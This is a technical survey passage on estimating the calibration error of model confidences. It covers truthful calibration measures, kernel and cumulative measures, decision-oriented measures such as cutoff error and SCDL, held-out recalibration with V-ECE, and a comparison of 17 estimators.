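A measure is truthful if a model gets its lowest expected score by reporting the true probabilities. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) show in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that binned ECE and the other measures they examined are not truthful. Suppose a model's true chance of being right is spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3 across 1,000 questions. If it reports these chances, its binned ECE with ten equal-mass bins averages about 0.039. If it reports 0.5 every time and all the answers go into one bin, the average is about 0.013. Both sets of reports are perfectly calibrated, but the uninformative one gets a score about three times lower because more of the noise averages out when all the answers share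 one bin.

Hartline and colleagues prove the stronger result that replacing all confidences with their average never raises binned ECE, smooth calibration error or distance from calibration, whatever the outcomes. The same is true of smooth ECE, because the absolute area under the smoothed curve is at least the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, and a constant confidence reaches this minimum at every bandwidth. In the worked example, reporting 0.75 on all 100 answers would lower smooth ECE from 0.034 to 0.02. A developer who selects or trains models on any of these scores therefore rewards confidences that are less informative about which answers are right.

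Their alternative, averaged two-bin calibration error, is truthful. It splits the answers into two bins at a random cut-off $q$ between 0 and 1, squares the sum of the residuals in each bin, and averages over all cut-offs:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\left[\frac{1}{n^2}\Big(\sum_{C_i<q}(Y_i-C_i)\Big)^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\Big(\sum_{C_i\ge q}(Y_i-C_i)\Big)^2\right].$$

If $p_i$ is the true probability that answer $i$ is correct, noise adds $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$ to the expected score, whatever confidences the model reports. The rest of the expected score is never negative and is 0 when the model reports the true probabilities, so honest reporting minimizes the total. The ordinary binned squared error divides each bin's squared sum by the bin's size. This makes the noise term grow with the number of occupied bins, so a model can lower its expected score by using fewer bins. Hartline and colleagues also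 construct a truthful version of binned squared error with equal-mass bins.

These results apply to a test in which the model reports all its confidences before seeing any outcomes. If it learns each outcome before the next question, it can use later reports to offset earlier chance errors. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) describes one such setting in which an honest forecaster's total distance from calibration grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of forecasts, while a strategic forecaster's grows far more slowly. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that no measure for sequential prediction can be exactly truthful and also reliably separate calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts, though approximate truthfulness is possible.

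Evaluations of language models usually score only the model's top answer. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows that a measure that is truthful for yes/no predictions is no longer truthful when applied to the confidence in that top answer, and gives a corrected version. For example, if a question has three options with true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, honestly choosing the first with confidence 0.5 gives an expected squared error of 0.25. Choosing the third with confidence 0.34 gives 0.18, even though that answer is less likely to be right and the confidence is too high.

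## Kernel calibration error and related measures

If a model is calibrated, its confidence in an answer doesn't help predict whether that confidence is too high or too low. Several measures test this by multiplying the errors in confidence by some function of the confidence and checking whether the products average to zero.

### Test functions

For a calibrated model, the residuals $Y - C$ average 0 at every confidence level, so they still average 0 after an evaluator multiplies each one by a weight $w(C)$ that depends only on confidence:

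$$\mathbb{E}\big[w(C)\,(Y-C)\big]=0 \quad\text{for every } w.$$

Statisticians call $w$ a test function. A weight of 1 everywhere compares overall accuracy with mean confidence. A weight of 1 inside a bin and 0 outside it isolates the gap in that bin. A weight of +1 where the model is underconfident and −1 where it is overconfident makes every gap count as positive, so the average is the true calibration error, which is the highest average that any weighting between −1 and 1 can give.

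Calibration error is therefore the largest weighted average over a class of test functions, and a smaller class gives a different measure:

| Weightings allowed | Measure |
|---|---|
| any function between −1 and 1 | true calibration error (L1) |
| functions between −1 and 1 that change no faster than confidence does | Kakade and Foster's smooth calibration error |
| 1 on one interval of confidence, 0 elsewhere (absolute value) | cutoff calibration error |
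| functions of limited size built from a kernel | kernel calibration error |

The class of weighting functions must be small enough that the calibration error can be estimated from the test. If all confidences in the test are different, an unrestricted weighting can match the sign of every residual, and the estimate is then the average absolute residual, which is about 0.32 for the calibrated model that reports confidences close to 0.8. A weighting that must give similar confidences similar weights cannot fit chance errors so closely.

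### The kernel form

A kernel $k(s,t)$ measures how close two confidences are. With $k(s,t)=\exp(-|s-t|/0.2)$, where 0.2 is the bandwidth, the value is 1 for equal confidences, 0.61 for confidences 0.1 apart and 0.08 for confidences 0.5 apart.

Adding up multiples of the kernel centred on different confidences produces a space of functions, with an inner product $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ that satisfies $w(C)=\langle w, k(C,\cdot)\rangle$. Kernel calibration error (KCE) allows every weighting in this space whose length is at most 1. The weighted average of the residuals then becomes

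$$\mathbb{E}\big[w(C)(Y-C)\big]=\langle w, m\rangle,\qquad m(t)=\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-C)\,k(C,t)\big].$$

The function $m$ is a smoothed curve of the residuals, much like the one behind smooth ECE. An inner product with a vector of length 1 is largest when the two point in the same direction, and its value is then the length of $m$. Squaring that length gives

$$\mathrm{KCE}^2=\langle m,m\rangle=\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-C)\,(Y'-C')\,k(C,C')\big],$$

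where $(C',Y')$ is a second answer drawn independently of the first. *h-calibration* (2025) sets out the same steps for confidence in a model's top answer. Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, derive a version for the full list of probabilities that a model gives to all options.

The binned squared error has the same structure. Its kernel is 0 for two answers in different bins and $1/w_b$ for two answers in the same bin, where $w_b$ is the bin's share of all answers. KCE replaces this sharp cut-off with a gradual one.

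Widmann and colleagues prove that when the kernel can approximate any continuous function, as the exponential kernel above can, KCE is 0 only for a calibrated model. KCE can still be small when the true calibration error is large. In the earlier example with confidence 0.501 on right answers and 0.499 on wrong ones, the true error is 0.499 and the KCE is about 0.035. With the exponential kernel, KCE is the pair-based measure that Błasiok and colleagues found to rise and fall with the distance from calibration.

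### Estimating it from pairs of answers

The estimate averages over all distinct pairs. With $D_i = Y_i - C_i$,

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KCE}^2}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} D_i\,D_j\,k(C_i,C_j).$$

Suppose a model gives three answers with confidences 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and gets the first wrong and the other two right. The residuals are −0.9, 0.2 and 0.4.

| Pair | Product of residuals | Kernel | Contribution |
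|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | −0.18 | 0.607 | −0.109 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | −0.36 | 0.223 | −0.080 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | +0.08 | 0.368 | +0.029 |

The average is −0.053. Two answers of similar confidence raise the estimate if they err in the same direction and lower it if they err in opposite directions. As with debiased ECE, the estimate can be negative. Widmann and colleagues define another version that also pairs each answer with itself. This version is never negative, but it is biased upwards and gives 0.077 here.

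The estimator of squared KCE is unbiased because, like the pair form of debiased ECE, it never multiplies a residual by itself. Taking the square root to estimate KCE reintroduces bias. The absolute error has no unbiased estimator because it is not differentiable at perfect calibration.

Unbiased kernel estimators are unbiased for the kernel-weighted quantity, not for the true squared calibration error, which no estimator can recover without assuming a smooth calibration curve. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* shows that if a model's confidences can take any value near 0.5, then for every estimator and every test size there is a population on which the estimator's average is off by at least 0.125.

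In the worked example with 100 answers at five confidence levels, the unbiased estimate is −0.0015. For a calibrated model with the same confidences, the estimate would average 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.0015, so KCE gives no more evidence of miscalibration than the other estimators did.

### Tests and false alarms

Widmann and colleagues argue that calibration errors lack a meaningful scale and that a p-value is easier to interpret. Here the p-value is the probability that a calibrated model would score at least as high as the model under test. They derive two kinds of test:

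- Distribution-free tests use an upper bound on the p-value that holds for any model and any number of questions.
- Asymptotic tests approximate the estimator's distribution for a calibrated model, and the approximation improves as the test grows.

The distribution-free bound is very loose. With 250 right-or-wrong answers and a kernel that never exceeds 1, the same type of bound would require an estimate above about 0.22 to reject calibration at the 5 per cent level. A model that is overconfident by 0.1 on every answer has a $\mathrm{KCE}^2$ of at most 0.01, far below that threshold.

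The researchers compared these tests with an existing one for binned ECE. They simulated 10,000 datasets of 250 predictions over ten classes from each of three models, one calibrated and two miscalibrated. For the calibrated model, the asymptotic kernel tests wrongly rejected calibration at about the chosen rate, while the binned ECE test did so too often. The asymptotic tests, especially the one that used all pairs, also reliably detected the miscalibrated models. The distribution-free tests had little power.

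Two features of the simulation limit what it implies for language models. By the paper's formulas, the miscalibrated models had true errors of 0.45 and about 0.71, so the results give little evidence about the tests' power to detect an error of 0.05. The binned estimator also had to sort lists of ten probabilities into cells, with ten bins per class, which created far more cells than predictions. In the paper's experiments, the binned test became less reliable as the number of classes grew, so it may do better when each prediction has a single confidence that the answer is right.

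The false alarms probably come from how the binned test simulates a calibrated model. It resamples the predictions with replacement, so some appear more than once and share a cell, where their chance errors partly average out. This makes the simulated scores too low, so a calibrated model's actual score looks unusually high by comparison. Keeping each confidence once and redrawing only the outcomes, as in the earlier simulation of null values, avoids the problem for both binned ECE and KCE.

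### A training penalty

Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain (not the Kumar of *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*) introduced the right-or-wrong version of KCE in 2018, before the general version, as the maximum mean calibration error (MMCE). *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) credits them with proving that MMCE is 0 exactly when the model is calibrated.

MMCE was designed as a measure that a network could minimise during training. Binned ECE is awkward for this because it can jump when a confidence crosses a bin edge, whereas the kernel changes continuously. The training objective adds a multiple of MMCE to the usual loss. *Improved Trainable Calibration Method for Neural Networks on Medical Imaging Classification* (2020) explains that correct predictions usually outnumber incorrect ones, which can limit the penalty's effect, so a second version reweights the two groups. *Calibration-Aware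 Bayesian Learning* (2023) uses the reweighted version and gives the exponential kernel as an example.

### Bandwidth and computing time

The ratio of KCE to the true calibration error depends on the kernel's bandwidth and on how the confidences are distributed, so KCE can't be read in percentage points. Suppose a model is overconfident by 0.1 on every answer, so its true calibration error is 0.10. If all its confidences are 0.8, its KCE is also 0.10. If they are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, its KCE is 0.071 with a bandwidth of 0.2 and 0.042 with a bandwidth of 0.05. If the kernel never exceeds 1, KCE is at most the true calibration error. Two KCE values are comparable only if both evaluators used the same kernel, and even then only roughly.

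Widmann and colleagues set the bandwidth to the median distance between pairs of predictions and leave the effect of this choice to future research. The rule can fail for stated confidences. If more than about 71 per cent of answers have the same stated confidence, more than half of all pairs are at distance 0, so the bandwidth is 0 and the kernel is undefined.

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of questions. Widmann and colleagues therefore offer a faster unbiased estimator that uses each answer in only one pair, and *Calibration tests beyond classification* (2022) develops several others that need less computation than the full calculation. Reducing the computation is rarely worthwhile for a language model test. With 10,000 questions there are about 50 million pairs, which an ordinary computer can handle. For a calibrated model, using each answer once makes the estimate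 noisier by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$. In the 100-answer example, the standard deviation rises from 0.0015 to 0.015.

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* defines rankECE, a measure that needs no bandwidth. It sorts the answers by confidence, multiplies each residual by the next one, and divides the sum of these products by $n$. For the three answers above, this gives $(0.08-0.18)/3\approx-0.033$. The expected value never exceeds the true squared calibration error and falls short of it by at most $(V+1)/n$, where $V$ is the total amount the gap between accuracy and confidence rises and falls across the confidence range.

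RankECE has this small bias but is noisier, because it uses only $n-1$ pairs. With 1,000 questions and uniform confidences, its standard deviation for a calibrated model is about 0.006, compared with 0.001 for the debiased estimator with 15 bins. A squared error of 0.006 corresponds to an RMS error of 0.076, so rankECE would often fail to detect errors of that size.

### Density-based estimators

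Some estimators with similar names use a kernel for another purpose. They estimate the calibration curve itself and then measure its distance from the diagonal. At each confidence, the estimated success rate is a weighted average of the outcomes:

$$\hat c(t)=\frac{\sum_i k(C_i,t)\,Y_i}{\sum_i k(C_i,t)}.$$

Averaging $|\hat c(C_i)-C_i|$ over the answers estimates the L1 error, and averaging its square estimates the squared error. For the same three answers and kernel, the L1 estimate is 0.27. Unlike KCE, it is in percentage points and approximates the true calibration error. But it has the same two biases as binned ECE, with the bandwidth in place of the number of bins.

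Zhang and colleagues proposed a kernel-based estimator of calibration error in 2020. Berta and colleagues report that Popordanoska and colleagues introduced a consistent estimator in 2022 for absolute, squared and similar errors over many classes, and another in 2024 for the calibration errors that correspond to scores such as the Brier score. Berta and colleagues object that neither estimator is guaranteed to give only overestimates or only underestimates of the true error.

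### Cumulative differences

Cumulative measures need neither bins nor a bandwidth. The evaluator sorts the answers by confidence and keeps a running total of the residuals, divided by $n$:

$$S_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{j}(Y_i-C_i),\qquad S_0=0.$$

If $S_j$ is plotted against $j/n$, the average slope over any stretch is the average gap between accuracy and confidence there. A calibrated model gives a nearly flat line. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* defines two scores from this line. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is its greatest distance from 0, and the Kuiper statistic is its range (maximum minus minimum). Gupta and colleagues derived the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic differently in 2021, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* confirms that the final formulas are identical.

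For the three answers, the running total goes from 0 to 0.133, then 0.200, then −0.100. Its greatest distance from zero is 0.2, and its range is 0.3. The range is also the largest total residual, in absolute value, over any run of consecutive answers. Here that run is just the wrong answer at confidence 0.9, which contributes 0.9/3 = 0.3.

For a calibrated model on a large test, the greatest distance averages about $1.25\,\sigma$ and the range about $1.60\,\sigma$, where $\sigma=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_i C_i(1-C_i)}$. With confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1, the null values are:

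| Questions | Greatest distance | Range | Binned ECE, 10 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.036 | 0.046 | 0.070 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.021 | 0.031 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.010 |

The lower null value is an advantage for a model that is overconfident at every level, because the range then equals the true calibration error. If the model is overconfident at some levels and underconfident at others, the range captures only part of the error. For the model with confidences from 0.5 to 1 that is right 75 per cent of the time at every level, the range is 0.0625 and the true error is 0.125.

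*Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* recommends the cumulative scores as the standard, and *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) adopts the range for the same reasons. In synthetic tests, binned errors settled at about the same level for a calibrated model and a miscalibrated one, however large the sample, while the cumulative scores fell towards 0 only for the calibrated model. But the level where the binned errors settled is the noise floor described earlier, which an evaluator can avoid by keeping the number of bins fixed as the test grows.

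The paper orders tied confidences at random, which adds noise to the running total within each group of ties. For stated confidences, it is better to read the total only at the end of each group. This gives a range of 0.02 in the 100-answer example, compared with about 0.05 for a calibrated model.

### Measures designed for decisions

People often use a model's confidence to decide whether to accept its answer. Suppose a user accepts answers with confidence of at least $\tau$, and the loss is $\tau$ for accepting a wrong answer and $1-\tau$ for rejecting a right one. Accepting is then the better choice exactly when the probability that the answer is right is at least $\tau$, so if the model is calibrated, the user makes the best decisions possible from confidence alone.

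Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, look for a measure that an evaluator can estimate reliably and that also limits the losses from such decisions. True calibration error limits these losses, because reinterpreting the confidences could not reduce the user's losses by more than that amount, but an evaluator cannot estimate it reliably without assumptions. The distance from calibration can be estimated, but it does not limit the losses. Suppose a model answers 75% of questions correctly, and its confidence is just above 0.75 on wrong answers and just below 0.75 on right ones. The distance is then close to 0, yet a user with a threshold of 0.75 gets every decision wrong.

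Their cutoff calibration error is the largest total residual over any interval of confidence, which is the population version of the cumulative range. They prove that switching to another acceptance rule can reduce a user's loss by at most twice this amount, if higher confidence never makes acceptance less likely under the new rule. In their simulations of 100 models with known calibration curves, cutoff error and true calibration error both tracked the avoidable losses, while distance from calibration was only noisily related to them.

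For any model, the estimate is within $(20+\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)})/\sqrt n$ of the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 10,000 questions and 95 per cent probability, that margin is 0.22, which is far larger than the null values above. The theorem therefore shows that the measure can be estimated, but its bound is too loose for setting error bars.

The restriction to rising rules matters in the earlier example, where a model is right on 95 per cent of its answers at 0.90 confidence and 90 per cent of its answers at 0.95. With a threshold of 0.925, the user accepts only the answers at 0.95 and loses 0.082 per answer on average. The best rising rule loses 0.069. Accepting only the answers at 0.90 would reduce the loss to 0.057, but Rossellini and colleagues consider such a rule unrealistic, like carrying an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20 and 50 per cent.

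Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, reply that ruling it out makes an assumption about the model's errors that is hard to check. They allow every reinterpretation but ask the user to round the confidences first. Their measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL), works as follows:

1. Choose a grid with spacing $1/m$, where $m$ is a power of two, and round each confidence at random to a neighbouring grid point so that its expected value stays the same.
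2. Compute the success rate at each grid point.
3. For each possible threshold, add up how far the success rates fall on the wrong side of it, weighted by the share of answers. Allow for the width of one grid step, and keep the largest total.
4. Choose the $m$ for which the larger of this total and $1/m$ is smallest. That larger number is the SCDL.

A user who rounds confidences the same way SCDL does can lose at most four times the SCDL through miscalibration, in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. SCDL's estimation error shrinks almost as fast as $n^{-1/2}$, compared with $n^{-1/3}$ for binned and smooth ECE under the same kind of guarantee. In experiments, SCDL had the lowest variance in most settings. Unlike cutoff error, it also tracked avoidable losses when the best reinterpretation was not an increasing function of confidence.

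The population values for two of the models above show how differently these measures are scaled:

| Measure | 95% right at 0.90, 90% right at 0.95 | Overconfident by 0.1, confidences from 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True calibration error | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| Smooth ECE | 0.030 | 0.100 |
| KCE, bandwidth 0.2 | 0.017 | 0.071 |
| KCE, bandwidth 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.042 |
| Cutoff calibration error | 0.025 | 0.100 |
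| SCDL | 0.017 | 0.009 |

Only SCDL ranks the uniformly overconfident model as the better one. For any single threshold, that model misleads the user only on answers whose confidence is less than 0.1 above the threshold, and these are at most a fifth of all its answers. The other model can mislead the user on every answer if the threshold is between 0.90 and 0.95.

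## Held-out recalibration and a comparison of the estimators

Correcting a miscalibrated model's confidences improves its score on a suitable loss, and the size of the improvement measures the model's calibration error. Berta and colleagues' V-ECE estimator fits a correction to some of the test answers and measures the improvement on the others, so chance patterns in the first group don't count as miscalibration.

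### Calibration error as an avoidable loss

The squared error is the simplest case. No correction lowers the Brier score more than replacing each confidence $C$ with its value on the calibration curve, $c(C)$, and the reduction equals the squared calibration error:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(C-Y)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(c(C)-Y)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(c(C)-C)^2\big].$$

In the worked example with 100 answers, this reduction is the 0.002 of the Brier score that came from squared calibration error.

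The absolute error needs another loss. Berta and colleagues prove that no fixed proper loss works, where a proper loss is one whose expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probability. With a smooth loss such as the Brier score, the cost of a small gap grows with its square. To make the cost proportional to the gap, the loss needs a sharp corner at the original confidence, and a fixed loss cannot have a corner at every confidence. The researchers therefore let the loss depend on the original confidence $C$. If the correction changes it to $z$, the loss is

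$$L_C(z,Y)=\begin{cases} C-Y & \text{if } z>C,\\ Y-C & \text{if } z<C,\\ 0 & \text{if } z=C.\end{cases}$$

Suppose a model is right on 80 per cent of its answers at 0.9 confidence. If the correction lowers this confidence, the loss is 0.1 on each right answer and −0.9 on each wrong one, for an average of $0.8\times0.1-0.2\times0.9=-0.10$. Leaving the confidence unchanged gives a loss of 0, so the correction reduces the loss by 0.10, which is the gap between confidence and accuracy. The reduction is the same whether the correction lowers the confidence to 0.89, 0.80 or 0.60, so estimating L1 error requires only the direction of the correction.

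### The algorithm

V-ECE estimates the L1 error in four steps:

1. Divide the test answers at random into five folds of about equal size.
2. Learn a correction from the confidences and outcomes in four of the folds.
3. Apply it to each answer in the fifth fold. Record $Y-C$ if the correction raises the confidence, $C-Y$ if it lowers it, and 0 if it leaves it unchanged.
4. Repeat until each fold has been the fifth one once, and average the recorded values over all answers.

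In symbols, the estimate is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\,(Y_i-C_i),$$

where $s_i$ is +1, −1 or 0 depending on the direction of the correction. As the previous section explained, no weighting of the residuals between −1 and 1 can average more than the true calibration error over the whole population. V-ECE learns its weights from other answers, so it is a lower bound in expectation. A single estimate can still be too high by chance.

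If the correction goes the wrong way, the estimate loses twice the true gap for that answer, because the gap counts as negative instead of positive. These mistakes tend to have little effect, because the direction is hardest to learn where the gap is small. The squared version is more sensitive to errors in the correction, because it falls short by the average squared distance between the correction and the true curve. In the example above, a correction from 0.9 to 0.65 still gives the full L1 error of 0.10, but it gives a squared error of $0.1^2-0.15^2=-0.0125$ instead of 0.01.

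For a perfectly calibrated model, V-ECE averages exactly 0 whatever correction it learns, because the residuals average 0 at every confidence. This holds only if negative estimates are kept. Berta and colleagues average the folds and then set a negative result to 0. This clipping can push the average above the true error, but by no more than the standard deviation of the unclipped estimate. With 1,000 questions and confidences spread uniformly from 0 to 1, the average clipped estimate for a perfectly calibrated model is below about 0.01, compared with 0.031 for binned ECE with ten bins.

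If we learn a separate direction for each of the five confidence levels in the worked example and put four answers from each level in every fold, V-ECE averages about −0.095 over all such splits, so the reported value would usually be 0. The average is this low because overall accuracy at each level is close to the confidence. When one fold has unusually many right answers, the other four folds have unusually few, so the correction learned from them tends to go in the wrong direction for that fold.

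### Over- and underconfidence

V-ECE can also separate the two kinds of error. Terms where the correction lowers the confidence estimate overconfidence, and terms where it raises the confidence estimate underconfidence:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i:\,s_i=-1}(C_i-Y_i)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac1n\sum_{i:\,s_i=+1}(Y_i-C_i).$$

The two parts add up to the total, and each is a lower bound on average.

Berta and colleagues define overconfidence slightly differently because they score the predicted probability of one of two classes. They call a prediction overconfident if it is too far from 0.5, so a prediction of 0.3 for an event with a true probability of 0.4 is overconfident. If a language model had 0.3 confidence in an answer with a 0.4 probability of being correct, it would count as underconfident under the formulas above.

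They tested the separation in three simulations, each averaged over ten runs. For an overconfident model with a true error of 0.129, they estimated overconfidence at 0.128 and underconfidence at 0. For a model that was overconfident on some predictions and underconfident on others, with a true error of 0.128, they estimated overconfidence at 0.062 and underconfidence at 0.063.

### Estimates from the same answers

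Binned ECE uses the same weighted average, but it gives every answer in a bin the sign of the bin's observed gap, which is calculated from the answers being scored. Held-out estimation removes the resulting noise bias because a chance gap in one set of answers does not predict the gap in another.

Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022) prove in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* that binned ECE is the average distance between the original confidences and the confidences after a correction fitted to the test set. This correction shifts all confidences in a bin by the same amount, chosen to minimise the Brier score. If it instead replaced each confidence with its bin's accuracy, the average distance would be what Roelofs and colleagues call label-binned calibration error, which is never lower than binned ECE.

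Any recalibration method can therefore serve as an estimator. The estimate is how far the method, once fitted to the test set, moves the confidences on average. But a flexible correction will fit some of the noise, and a restrictive one may be unable to match the true curve. Kängsepp and colleagues suggest choosing the number of bins by cross-validation, fitting on some folds and comparing Brier scores on the rest. They favor fewer bins if the loss differs by less than 0.1 per cent. This limits overfitting, but the final estimate still comes from the answers used to fit the correction.

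The researchers tested such estimators on image classifiers, using a collection of five million synthetic images. They used a million of these to estimate the true calibration curves. They then recalibrated three networks in six ways and evaluated the results on 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 images. The best method depended on the purpose:

- For the calibration curve, a continuous line made of straight segments was best. It was off by 0.0063 on average, compared with 0.0095 for 15 equal-mass bins.
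- For the size of the calibration error, 15 debiased bins were among the best methods, because errors in different parts of the curve partly cancelled.
- For ranking the six recalibrated versions, isotonic regression was best. For confidence in the top prediction, its ranking had a correlation of 0.66 with the true one.

### A benchmark of 17 estimators

Berta and colleagues compared V-ECE with other estimators on 176 two-class classifiers for tabular data. The classifiers covered eight types of model, including linear models, random forests and neural networks, on each of 22 datasets. The test sets had 947 to 9,632 cases.

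To create data with a known error, they fitted TabICLv2, a pretrained model for tabular data, to up to 10,000 separate predictions from each classifier. This gave every test prediction a "true" probability, from which they drew new labels. They did this three times per classifier and applied 17 estimators to the resulting 528 simulated tests. Eight of the estimators were versions of V-ECE, each with a different correction method. The default version starts with temperature scaling and then improves the correction with small decision trees.

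The tables below show selected results. The error score divides an estimator's error on each test by the largest error of any estimator and averages the results. Relative error is the total error across all tests as a share of the total true calibration error. Rank correlation shows how well an estimator ordered the eight models on each dataset. These are the results for L1 error:

| Estimator | Error score | Relative error | Median estimate ÷ truth | Tests overestimated | Rank correlation |
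|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-ECE, beta calibration | 0.20 | 22% | 0.84 | 24% | 0.68 |
| V-ECE, default | 0.21 | 22% | 0.84 | 27% | 0.66 |
| Binned ECE, equal-mass | 0.24 | 28% | 1.21 | 75% | 0.71 |
| Binned ECE, equal-width | 0.28 | 34% | 1.33 | 88% | 0.79 |
| Isotonic regression, in-sample | 0.29 | 34% | 1.40 | 93% | 0.79 |
| Smooth ECE | 0.33 | 37% | 1.43 | 87% | 0.78 |
| Density-based ECE | 0.78 | 88% | 2.20 | 97% | 0.59 |

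Both binned estimators used 15 bins. V-ECE had the lowest error but usually underestimated the calibration error, while the in-sample methods usually overestimated it. Beta calibration, which fits a smooth curve with three parameters, did as well as the default correction and was almost 500 times faster.

Because the population value of smooth ECE never exceeds the true L1 error, its overestimates must come from sampling noise.

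The density-based estimator shows that holding out data is not enough. It leaves out each case when estimating the success rate at that case's confidence, but it then measures the distance between the estimated rate and the confidence, so noise in the estimated curve still counts as miscalibration. When Berta and colleagues used the same curve only as the correction in V-ECE, the relative error fell from 88 to 31 per cent.

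For squared error, the debiased estimator did best:

| Estimator | Error score | Relative error | Median estimate ÷ truth | Tests overestimated | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased ECE | 0.09 | 25% | 0.97 | 45% | 0.62 |
| V-ECE, default | 0.11 | 25% | 0.48 | 16% | 0.70 |
| V-ECE, beta calibration | 0.12 | 38% | 0.48 | 16% | 0.66 |
| Binned ECE, equal-mass | 0.16 | 38% | 1.39 | 66% | 0.62 |
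| Isotonic regression, in-sample | 0.21 | 62% | 2.12 | 95% | 0.72 |
| Binned ECE, equal-width | 0.26 | 77% | 2.54 | 94% | 0.65 |
| Density-based ECE | 0.84 | 289% | 7.05 | 98% | 0.32 |

The difference between debiased ECE and default V-ECE was not statistically significant. But debiased ECE had almost no bias and took a tiny fraction of V-ECE's computing time, while V-ECE's estimates were typically only half the true squared error. There is little reason to prefer V-ECE for measuring the size of the squared error.

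The main text of the paper disagrees with these appendix tables in several places. In the main text, Berta and colleagues call equal-mass binned ECE statistically tied with default V-ECE on L1 error, while the appendix marks it as significantly less accurate. They also say that V-ECE beats debiased ECE on squared error. For L1 error, they give overestimation rates of 69 to 98 per cent for most in-sample methods and 13 to 34 per cent for the V-ECE variants, compared with 72 to 98 per cent and 6 to 27 per cent in the appendix. Both sets of figures show that in-sample methods usually overestimate calibration error and V-ECE usually underestimates it, but the disagreements leave the order of the closest competitors uncertain.

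### Ranking models

The most accurate estimator of L1 error was worse than some others at ranking models. Equal-width binned ECE and isotonic regression each identified the best-calibrated of the eight models in 59 per cent of tests. Smooth ECE did so in 45 per cent and default V-ECE in 32 per cent, while a random choice would be right in 12.5 per cent. Berta and colleagues explain that an estimator can overestimate the error of every model on a dataset without changing their order. The good result for isotonic regression matches what Kängsepp and colleagues found on images.

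Roelofs and colleagues, by contrast, found that equal-width binned ECE was poor at choosing between recalibration methods. But recalibrated versions of one model may all have small errors, so noise can easily change their order, while the errors of eight different types of model may differ more. An estimator that ranks different models well may therefore not pick the best recalibration of a single model.

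### How far the results apply

V-ECE's developers ran the benchmark, and its "true" probabilities come from a fitted model, TabICLv2. They chose this model because none of the competing estimators uses it, which avoids an obvious advantage for V-ECE. They acknowledge that its estimation noise may make the simulated calibration curves rougher than real ones. The significance tests are only indicative, because classifiers trained on the same dataset are not independent.

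Most of the classifiers were already nearly calibrated, so the noise was large compared with the true calibration error, which favors estimators that tend to underestimate it. For a language model with a true error of 0.2, the choice of estimator would probably matter much less.

None of the classifiers was a language model, and the benchmark did not test confidences that take only a few round values. Every test set had at least 947 cases. On a 200-question test, V-ECE would fit each correction to 160 answers, so the correction would more often go in the wrong direction.

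For multiclass models, V-ECE can also score the full list of probabilities. On 168 such classifiers, its default version had a relative L1 error of 26 per cent, against 111 per cent for the density-based estimator. Scoring the full list could be useful for multiple-choice questions if the evaluator has a probability for every option. These error figures do not apply to the usual score, which uses only the confidence in the chosen answer.

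An evaluator who tries several corrections should not simply report the highest V-ECE. Each V-ECE is a lower bound on average, but the highest of several may not be, because picking the highest favors estimates that are too high by chance.

### All estimators compared

In the table below, "noise" stands for noise bias and "cancellation" for discretisation bias.

| Estimator | What it estimates | Direction of bias | Settings to choose | How to interpret it |
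|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binned ECE | L1 error after averaging within bins | Up from noise, down from cancellation | Number and type of bins | Percentage points, compared with the null value |
| One bin per stated value | L1 error | Up from noise | Whether to merge rare values | Percentage points, compared with the null value |
| Sweep | Binned L1 or RMS error | Up from noise, down from cancellation, especially if the curve is flat | None, but assumes a rising curve | Percentage points |
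| Isotonic regression | Squared or L1 error | Up from noise, down if the true curve falls | None, but assumes a rising curve | Possible reduction in Brier score, or percentage points |
| Debiased ECE, squared | Binned squared error | Almost none from noise, down from cancellation | Number and type of bins | Squared units, can be negative |
| Debiased ECE, absolute | Binned L1 error | Up from remaining noise, down from cancellation | Bins and number of simulations | Percentage points |
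| Smooth ECE | Smoothed error related to distance from calibration | Up from noise | None | Same scale as confidence, but not comparable with L1 error |
| Logit-smoothed ECE | L1 error after adding noise to the confidences | Up or down | Amount of added noise | Percentage points |
| Squared kernel calibration error | Kernel-weighted squared error | None if the estimate uses only distinct pairs | Kernel and bandwidth | No natural scale, best used in a test |
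| RankECE | Squared error | Slightly down | None | Squared units, very noisy |
| Density-based ECE | L1 or squared error | Up from noise, down from too much smoothing | Kernel and bandwidth | Percentage points or squared units |
| Cumulative range | Largest total gap over an interval of confidence | Up from noise | None | Equals L1 error if all gaps have the same sign |
| SCDL | Loss that users could avoid in decisions | Up from noise for a calibrated model | None | Limits users' losses from miscalibration |
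| Averaged two-bin error | Squared total residuals on either side of a random cut-off | Up from noise | None | Compares models without rewarding vaguer confidences |
| V-ECE, L1 | L1 error | Down on average before clipping | Correction method and number of folds | Percentage points, with 0 meaning no detectable error |

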